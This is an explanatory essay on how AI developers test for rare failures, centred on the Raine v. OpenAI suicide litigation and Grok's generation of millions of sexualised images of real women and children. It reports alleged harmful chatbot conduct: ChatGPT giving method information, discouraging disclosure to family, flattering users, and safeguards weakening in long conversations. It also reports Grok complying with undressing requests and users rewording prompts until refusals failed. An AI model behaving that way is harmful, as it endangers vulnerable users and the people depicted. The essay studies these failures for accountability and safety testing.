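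OpenAI says that the method could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Other researchers are trying to provoke rare failures deliberately and then calculate how often they would occur in normal use. Angell and colleagues do this by making an unsafe version of a model, sampling its answers, and giving less weight to those that the original would seldom produce. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than by asking repeatedly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a similar estimate for extreme resource consumption in ten freely available models and two leading commercial ones.

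The sample also left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well discuss their most private troubles in these excluded conversations. The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, so it might miss harm that builds up over several exchanges, although early trials with several replies did not improve the estimates.

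Realistic test questions help only if someone can recognise a bad answer, which is why OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 missed the flattery. In a newer approach described on OpenAI's alignment blog, models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. This can uncover problems that nobody has identified, but it would work badly for flattery, which tends to please people.

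Outsiders can replicate the simulation, but with worse data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A developer with millions of recent conversations is therefore much better placed than any journalist to find failures that are reasonably common in everyday use.

### Harm that does not appear in the conversation

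Even a perfect sample of conversations would miss some harm, because nothing in the conversations shows it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, which uses deceptive emails to get people to open a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked web page, which the model is never shown. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would be absurd. Similarly, a model cannot detect whether an essay question is homework, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

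*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made a similar point about altered photographs, which can be part of an art project the subject consented to or a way to harass her without her consent. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Whether an action is safe depends on what the user intended and had the authority to permit, and the text the model reads may not show either.

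If this is right, a developer can be certain that a kind of misuse will happen and still have no test that would catch it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in the filters that check emails for dangerous links. They also favour monitoring. An analyst who can look through hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model that must judge each request as it arrives. But monitoring can produce false alarms too, and when they wrote, developers had published very little about how well it worked.

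They also point out that a developer may prefer not to look for misuses it cannot prevent, because if it finds one, it will have to admit that it released the model knowing about it. They therefore want outsiders to lead that kind of red teaming.

The argument is strong for phishing but applies less broadly than its title suggests. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also leave aside the harm to people who rely on a chatbot's bad advice.

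Many of the failures that outsiders exposed in 2025 and 2026 were visible in the output itself. For example, ChatGPT gave affirmations about hunger to a user who appeared to have an eating disorder. The user had supplied enough context for a tester to see that the reply was wrong without knowing anything more about them.

Sexual images of real adults are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed them as another exception, then changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model lacks the context to determine whether the person pictured has consented. But they still thought a developer could reasonably refuse all requests for nudes, whereas it could hardly refuse all requests for emails. Missing context is a better excuse when refusing every similar request would do innocent users a lot of harm.

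### Which failures scale excuses

A failure can be rare among all messages but common among messages from people in a particular situation. Suppose that one message in 100,000 comes from a person in a particular kind of crisis, and that the model answers one in ten of those messages dangerously. The failure then occurs once in a million messages, and 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. But a tester who writes 50 different messages of the kind people in that crisis would send has a 99.5% chance of finding it. A large user base therefore doesn't excuse a developer for missing this failure if the developer had reason to think of the crisis.

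The scale of public use is a much better excuse for missing a failure that is rare even among similar questions, such as an odd phrase getting past a safeguard once in a million attempts. But if a reporter's plain questions produce a harmful answer one time in 20, 100 similar tests by the developer would have had a 99.4% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

That calculation has to include failed attempts. If a million people try to make a chatbot misbehave and one succeeds, the public sees a single screenshot and may assume it was easy. A reporter who repeats the question 20 times and publishes all the results provides much better evidence of how easy it is.

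Scale also makes some failures easier to expect. A developer that plans for a billion uses knows that a failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen about 1,000 times, even if it can't say what the failure will be. It can be excused for not finding every such failure before release, but not for being unable to hear about them afterwards or correct them quickly.

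## ChatGPT and users at risk of suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. He had been using an earlier version of the same model, GPT-4o. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. OpenAI had written rules, tests and detection software for conversations about suicide, although it had no release test for flattery. *Raine v. OpenAI* is largely about why the suicide safeguards did not protect Adam.

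Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was writing to it about suicide. The *First Amended Complaint* by his family's lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note. These claims and the figures that follow are one side's allegations.

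### What the automated system allegedly flagged

OpenAI has moderation software, separate from the chatbot, that estimates the probability that a message or picture contains self-harm, violence or sexual content. Edelson PC alleges that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with an estimated probability above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, and by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

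The lawyers allege that nobody intervened and that no safeguard ended a conversation, notified his parents or put him in touch with a person, although OpenAI could send messages to human reviewers. They add that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books.

One flagged message is weak evidence of danger, because it may come from a novelist, a student or somebody worried about a friend. Innocent explanations become much less likely when one account produces hundreds of flags at a rising rate. The software allegedly gave a risk score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died. Scoring each item separately would have missed that final warning, but a review of the whole account would have drawn on months of evidence.

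It is less clear what anyone at OpenAI knew. The lawyers describe the scores as a record made at the time but don't explain how they obtained them. OpenAI also offers moderation software to outside programmers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it later. In that case, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected. Even scores stored at the time would not show that anyone on staff was warned, and the *New York Times* found that OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for psychological distress.

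### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers wrote that the full chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They said the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that he had asked people for help and been ignored.

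OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. In the filing, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI blamed any harm partly or wholly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

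The prohibition in OpenAI's terms of use is poor evidence that the company could not have foreseen this use. A company prohibits something because it expects some customers to try it, and a clause in a contract is unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager. The prohibition may still affect how much OpenAI owes the family, but that is a separate legal question.

The hundred referrals help OpenAI's case more, because they suggest that one safeguard was working. But if ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, the danger was plainly detectable, and OpenAI has to explain why the response never went beyond referrals.

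The claim that Adam disguised his intentions should be taken seriously, because a chatbot can't check whether a user is telling the truth, and one that refused every writer working on a story about suicide would be much less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context would excuse a developer that saw only the cover story, but it is a weaker excuse if Adam had already told the chatbot his real intentions, as his family alleges.

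The full transcripts should settle some of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selectively from Adam's chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### Rules that already covered these conversations

OpenAI had known about this kind of harm for years. Its July 2022 guidelines called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", on subjects including self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content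 to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

The family's lawyers say these changes removed a vital safeguard. Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The lawyers describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but as the complaint reproduces it, the rule covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The later rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. There is also a humane reason for the change, since a flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling more alone.

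OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT should keep talking to people in crisis. Some of those conversations were bound to become very long, so the company had a specific reason to test long conversations before it released GPT-4o.

### Single messages and long conversations

In a single-message test, the developer sends the model one question, grades the reply and starts a new conversation for the next question. In real use, a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of earlier messages may affect how it responds to a dangerous request.

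On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The family's lawyers argue that the company either found the weakness before launch and released the model anyway, or found it afterwards and told nobody.

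OpenAI's published results indicate roughly when its standard tests changed. By August 2025, models were doing so well on its older set of questions that the scores were no longer informative. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported results from a harder set in which each conversation had several rounds. It had introduced this set that July with the release of ChatGPT agent, three months after Adam's death and 14 months after the launch of GPT-4o. The company may have tested longer conversations earlier, in red teaming or unpublished work.

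Edelson PC compares GPT-4o's score of 100% on single-message requests for self-harm instructions with its score of 73.5% on such requests in conversations of several rounds. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before launch almost entirely with single messages. The longer conversations were also harder in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from length. The 73.5% score also does not mean that ChatGPT failed a quarter of the suicidal people who used it.

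The failure rate does suggest that the weakness was easy to find with the right kind of test. If a model fails 26.5% of such conversations, a tester who tries ten has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Writing ten realistic conversations would have taken some expertise in suicide prevention, but no unusual resources.

### Results since the lawsuit

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version on conversations chosen to be difficult, scoring each by the share of its replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

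| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who express an intention to harm themselves | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |

The last two tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, and the scores on them were by far the worst. This is partly because the company built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly. But the rapid improvement suggests that OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem earlier by measuring it earlier.

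*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new model complied with the company's rules 91% of the time, up from 77%, on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across all topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the replies they judged, so even experts have no settled standard for a good answer. OpenAI also built a set of long conversations likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them.

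Progress since then has been uneven. In the card for GPT-5.1, published in November 2025, OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 85.8% for self-harm instructions, five points higher than the same model's score in the October addendum. Differences of a few points between models may therefore mean little. OpenAI also reported that the slower, reasoning version of GPT-5.1 had become worse at handling self-harm requests that included pictures. This was worrying because Adam had sent ChatGPT photographs of his injuries.

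In early 2026, shortly before it released GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI began using conversations with simulated users to test how models handle self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Unlike a fixed transcript, a simulated user can respond to what the model says by persisting, changing the subject or becoming more distressed.

OpenAI's next step, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), was to use short notes to carry serious warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited period. OpenAI reported that the notes and related changes improved safe replies by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it did not give the starting score, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

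Outside tests suggest that chatbots also have difficulty recognising danger that the user doesn't state. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each for the company Mpathic. Six leading models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Chatbots can also mishandle explicit statements. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, in January 2026, and within weeks researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that it showed crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Becker's Behavioral Health, in *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, called the study the first independent safety review of the product.

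### The week of testing in May 2024

The Raines' lawyers trace the failure to the launch of GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. In the original complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), they say this "made proper safety testing impossible". In the amended complaint, they add that the company compressed months of planned evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

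The complaint attributes the one-week figure to unnamed "reports". Its strongest support is an unnamed OpenAI employee's remark that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. It also quotes the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, as admitting that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of the launch and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These remarks make a rushed schedule quite believable, but none shows that Altman overruled anyone.

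OpenAI did not address the schedule in its November 2025 and February 2026 public statements about the litigation. In the later one, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. In April 2025, Altman had answered broader criticism of OpenAI's safety work by pointing to its track record and defending its policy of learning from releases.

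Even if the allegation is true, a longer testing period might not have helped Adam. The preparedness team's job was to look for catastrophic risks, and nothing in the complaint shows that OpenAI had planned to test long conversations with suicidal users and then dropped those tests for lack of time. If its standard tests used single messages, another month could have produced many more reassuring scores without showing how the model behaved in long conversations.

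OpenAI also had 11 months between the launch and Adam's death to run the missing tests. It updated GPT-4o several times in that period and could see how people were using it. The rushed launch may be evidence of the company's priorities, but the 11 months matter more to whether it could have found this failure.

### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users that August, according to an OpenAI figure cited by plaintiffs' lawyers, so the estimate implies more than a million such users a week.

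OpenAI warns that the estimate is uncertain because small errors matter a great deal when software searches for something rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 people who had no thought of suicide, those mistakes alone would amount to about 0.1% of all users, or two-thirds of the reported figure. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the estimate may include. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out people who only hinted at their intentions.

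Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis, so the number also does not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Some of these users may find it helpful. Multiplying a million people by the 9% failure rate in OpenAI's tests would also be wrong, because the test conversations were unusually difficult.

OpenAI's figure shows that suicidal people use ChatGPT every day. If only one in 1,000 of them received a dangerous answer, that would still be about 1,000 people every week. OpenAI published the figure six months after Adam died, so it can't prove what the company knew in 2024. But OpenAI could have expected such users without an exact figure, because it knew how large its audience was and had already written rules for them.

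The same number makes intervention harder. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of a million people, the work would take about 167,000 hours a week and require more than 4,000 full-time staff. Strangers would also be reading some of people's most private messages. OpenAI could not reasonably have been expected to review everyone, but it could have started with the accounts that showed the most persistent signs of danger. Based on his family's description, Adam's would have been among them.

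Some responses do not require a reviewer to read every conversation or call the police. In the weeks after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls. It released the controls in September 2025, about nine months after its software had allegedly begun to flag Adam's messages every week. They can notify parents if a teenager seems to be in distress, but the Raines' lawyers object that they work only if parents find them and turn them on. OpenAI later let adults choose a trusted contact for it to alert.

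### The California cases

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025 lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate their cases with it, so that one judge could handle the questions they share. Five of the eight cases were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it.

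Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the ChatGPT lawsuits on 3 February 2026 and included four more cases. His order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431) paused all 12 until a coordination judge took over. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is legally a product or whether OpenAI was at fault. California's Judicial Council then ordered the cases to proceed together in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

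The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to search terabytes of data and question many employees under oath. This could reveal what outsiders don't know, such as when staff first noticed that safeguards weakened in long conversations and whom they told. TIME reported that the Raines' lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, which is much harder than proving that it could have foreseen them.

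In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is accurate, tests built around users who say they are suicidal might not have covered a case like his, even if the test conversations were long.

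## Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. Two estimates put the number of sexualised images Grok posted within about two weeks at 1.8 million and 3 million. Users needed only one short request to get such an image, and the results appeared in public, whereas ChatGPT's most dangerous replies to suicidal users allegedly came in long, private conversations.

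Musk's company xAI developed Grok. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX*.

### Warnings before the wave

People had been making fake sexual images of real women for years. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. "Nudifying" apps then made it easy to produce fakes from a photograph of a clothed person. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has described how schoolboys used these apps against female classmates.

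The victims were increasingly private individuals. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets on the message board 4chan, up from 4.7% in earlier studies. Celebrities were targeted too, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, mentions the widely reported scandal over fake images of the singer Taylor Swift. Other social networks also knew of the problem. In June 2025 Meta sued the maker of a nudifying app for repeatedly advertising on its platforms, according to *June 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025).

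Journalists had also written about Grok itself. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, lists a May 2025 report by Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". That August xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that it made topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The Consumer Federation of America and other campaign groups asked federal and state authorities to investigate.

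xAI had a specific reason to expect sexual images of real people. Seven months before the wave of these images, a journalist had described the same chatbot removing women's clothes in images in the same public setting. A class action filed in January 2026 alleges that xAI's executives knew Grok could make explicit images from real photographs, according to CyberScoop's *Grok undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI*. No internal messages showing who knew what have become public yet.

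The plaintiffs also cite Grok's published system prompt, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless a separate policy section imposed them (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). They read this as an instruction to make any sexual image a user wanted, but a developer can allow fictional nudity and still prohibit nude images of real people. On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". To follow that rule, Grok has to tell real people from imaginary ones reliably, so the company had an obvious reason to test whether Grok could.

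### From a bikini joke to millions of images

In late 2025 X added Grok's image-editing tools to its social network. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request to change it, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of these requests.

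Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

The woman who leads the January class action posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Her lawyers say that the image stayed up for three days, that more than 100 people viewed it, and that X refused to remove it when she complained. On 7 January the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, said it had found topless pictures of young girls that users of a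 dark-web forum attributed to Grok (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026).

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it stopped Grok's X account from putting real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The account then no longer responded to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. The company also said it was blocking such images "where it's illegal", so the protection depended on local law. In early February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the person had not consented.

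The company took eight days from Musk's post to impose its first limit and two weeks to impose a more direct one. By then outsiders had documented the problem in detail. On 5 January the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images and 50,000 user requests. X could have suspended image editing while it worked on a better safeguard, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within four days of full release.

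### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December, and classified them with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH applied these proportions to all 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children.

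Sampling error is a minor problem with a random sample of 20,000 images. Even for the rare images of children, it gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total. How CCDH defined and classified the images matters more. It counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so Musk's picture of himself would have qualified. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH also did not consider what users had asked Grok for. The total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist, and includes any that people made of themselves. Judging from a picture whether somebody is under 18 is also uncertain.

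For a separate *New York Times* estimate, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to identify images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
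| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% contained people in minimal clothing |

None of these figures is a count of the people whose photographs Grok altered without their consent. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin came closer by reading about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. The sample was small, and the proportion may not hold for all of Grok's images. All these studies also covered only material on X, so they missed whatever people made privately in Grok's app.

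The true number of victims is therefore unknown, but it would have to be far lower than these estimates for the failure to be rare. CCDH also found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January.

### What an ordinary test would have found

"Remove her clothes" is the first thing a tester would try, whereas most of the failures that developers can be excused for missing appear only with an odd phrase or after thousands of attempts. If Grok had obeyed only one in ten requests to undress someone, a tester who made 30 would have had a 96% chance of seeing it comply at least once.

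Such tests are well established. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces into nude images, and 70% of the services complied. xAI could have photographed consenting adults on its staff and prompted the new editing tool to undress them in the photos.

Outsiders know little about what xAI tested. Plaintiffs in the class action allege that the company "did not use appropriate red teaming" and that standard safeguards would have prevented the images. In a separate suit, three Tennessee teenagers allege that nearly every other AI company recognised the danger and adopted such safeguards, according to Greenberg's *Teenagers Sue Musk's Grok Over Sexualised Deepfakes of Minors*. Plaintiffs have an interest in making these claims, and lawyers usually write a first complaint before they can see a defendant's records. xAI says that Grok repeatedly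 refused one abuser's requests, so it did have some safeguards. But if staff tried plain requests on the editing tool before its release, they very probably saw it fail; otherwise, they skipped one of the easiest tests available.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented. This does little to excuse xAI, because a developer can refuse all sexualised edits of real people, and X adopted a version of that rule on 14 January. In Reuters' February test, the user had even told Grok that there was no consent.

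### Whether the user alone is responsible

The company's main defence is that its users broke the rules. On 23 November 2026, X's safety team said that neither X nor Grok allows sexual material involving children, or explicit pictures of real people without their consent (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The team said that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had strengthened them and was working with law enforcement.

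There is a serious argument for holding users responsible. A person who uses Grok to undress a neighbour in a photograph chooses the victim and knows what he is doing. We don't usually blame the maker of a photo editor for what a customer does with it, and no safeguard will stop everyone. Punishing abusers also puts the blame on the people with the worst intentions.

SpaceX is suing at least two people in the United States over such images, including Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* describes the complaint, which says Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of many adults and children to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. Grok refused "numerous" requests, but he kept changing the wording until some succeeded. South Carolina has charged him with eight counts of sexually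 exploiting minors. xAI wants him to pay damages and cover its costs in any lawsuits his victims bring against it.

The Harwood case supports xAI's claim that some users worked hard to defeat its safeguards. It also raises the question of why he could continue for ten weeks. A chatbot may be unable to judge one ambiguous request, but a user who repeatedly asks it to undress a child gives the developer clear reason to review his account. xAI itself says that Grok refused many of his requests.

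A class action that plaintiffs expanded in July 2026 presents a harder case for the company. It alleges that the stepfather of a Wyoming woman, now in her 20s, used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images of her from a single photograph taken when she was 11, according to Michigan Public (2026). The lawsuit also alleges that xAI's child-safety system intervened only after an especially violent request, when it sent a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026). If those figures are right, Grok made thousands of images before the system intervened. US law requires internet companies to report suspected child abuse images to the center, and the plaintiffs say that xAI failed to do so adequately.

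The defence that users deliberately evaded safeguards also doesn't fit the January wave, in which many users simply asked Grok to put someone in a bikini. Grok isn't much like a photo editor either, because the user supplied a sentence and the company's system altered the photograph, then published the result from its own account. A Minnesota law makes a similar distinction, according to Mai and colleagues. It prohibits the owner of a service from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person, but exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

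A user's guilt also doesn't settle whether the developer is responsible. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, considers the criminal liability of the user and the provider separately. Foreseeability is part of the rules courts use to decide when a company is responsible for someone else's crime. Lawsuits against users come after the harm, and a couple of them cannot do much about millions of images, although they may deter some people.

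xAI has also used its user agreement against a victim. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. One was a photograph of her at 14, altered to show her in a bikini, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNB. xAI countersued in Texas, arguing that the agreement required her to bring her case there, according to Al Jazeera's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*. This argument about which court should hear the case has no bearing on whether xAI could have foreseen the images.

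### Whether an obvious fake can invade privacy

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing SpaceX because Grok users made sexualised images of her. The company denies her claims and argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

The argument has some logic, because an invented nude image does not reveal a fact about a person's body as a stolen photograph does. But the images used the women's real faces and often started from their own photographs. Many were realistic, and the lead plaintiff in the California class action feared that her employer or colleagues would think she had taken the picture of her herself. Her lawyers say the image had no label identifying it as AI-generated. Victims can also feel humiliated by a picture that everyone knows is fake.

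Mai and colleagues explain that in English criminal law, the offences of creating and sharing an intimate image without consent apply equally to synthetic images. This does not decide Asato's case, because a claim for breach of privacy has its own requirements. Even if the company wins on that point, it will have shown only that breach of privacy was the wrong claim to bring. X's own rules already treat explicit images of real people as harmful when those people have not consented.

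### When the test itself is a crime

Developers cannot easily test whether a model will make child abuse images. The obvious test is to ask for one, but if the safeguard fails, the tester has created the image, which can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose.

US law bans synthetic images of child abuse if they are obscene or depict a real, identifiable child, and has no exemption for testing. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, reports that developers either test substitutes or avoid such tests. Even the hotlines that may lawfully store abuse images cannot generate new ones to test a model. Only law enforcement can, and it may lack the money or technical skill.

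By testing substitutes, a developer can find strong grounds to suspect a dangerous ability without ever producing an illegal image. Thorn suggests that if a model can draw a child and can draw a nude adult, it can probably combine them. Kale and colleagues demonstrated the principle with harmless features. They trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses, although they had seen no examples. In related research, a model still produced children in glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children from its training data. The developer still cannot directly measure how often the finished product's safeguards would fail.

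The legal risk discourages careful organisations too. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) reports an engineer at the nonprofit Thorn saying that it would do more red teaming if the law were clearer. Arkansas protects some testers under state law, but they could still face federal charges. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow exemption, which could cover only a company's employees and contractors so that abusers could not pose as safety researchers. A pending federal bill, described in Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), would give developers some protection when they search training data for abuse images, but not when they test what a model produces.

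Britain went further in November 2025, when the government announced that it would let authorised technology firms and child-safety charities test models for child sexual abuse imagery before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Section 111 lets ministers authorise organisations to run these tests. The legal defence for testers also covers intimate images of adults made without consent and extreme pornography, according to the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. But the government was still putting the scheme into operation in November 2026, so it could not have helped xAI before the wave of Grok images.

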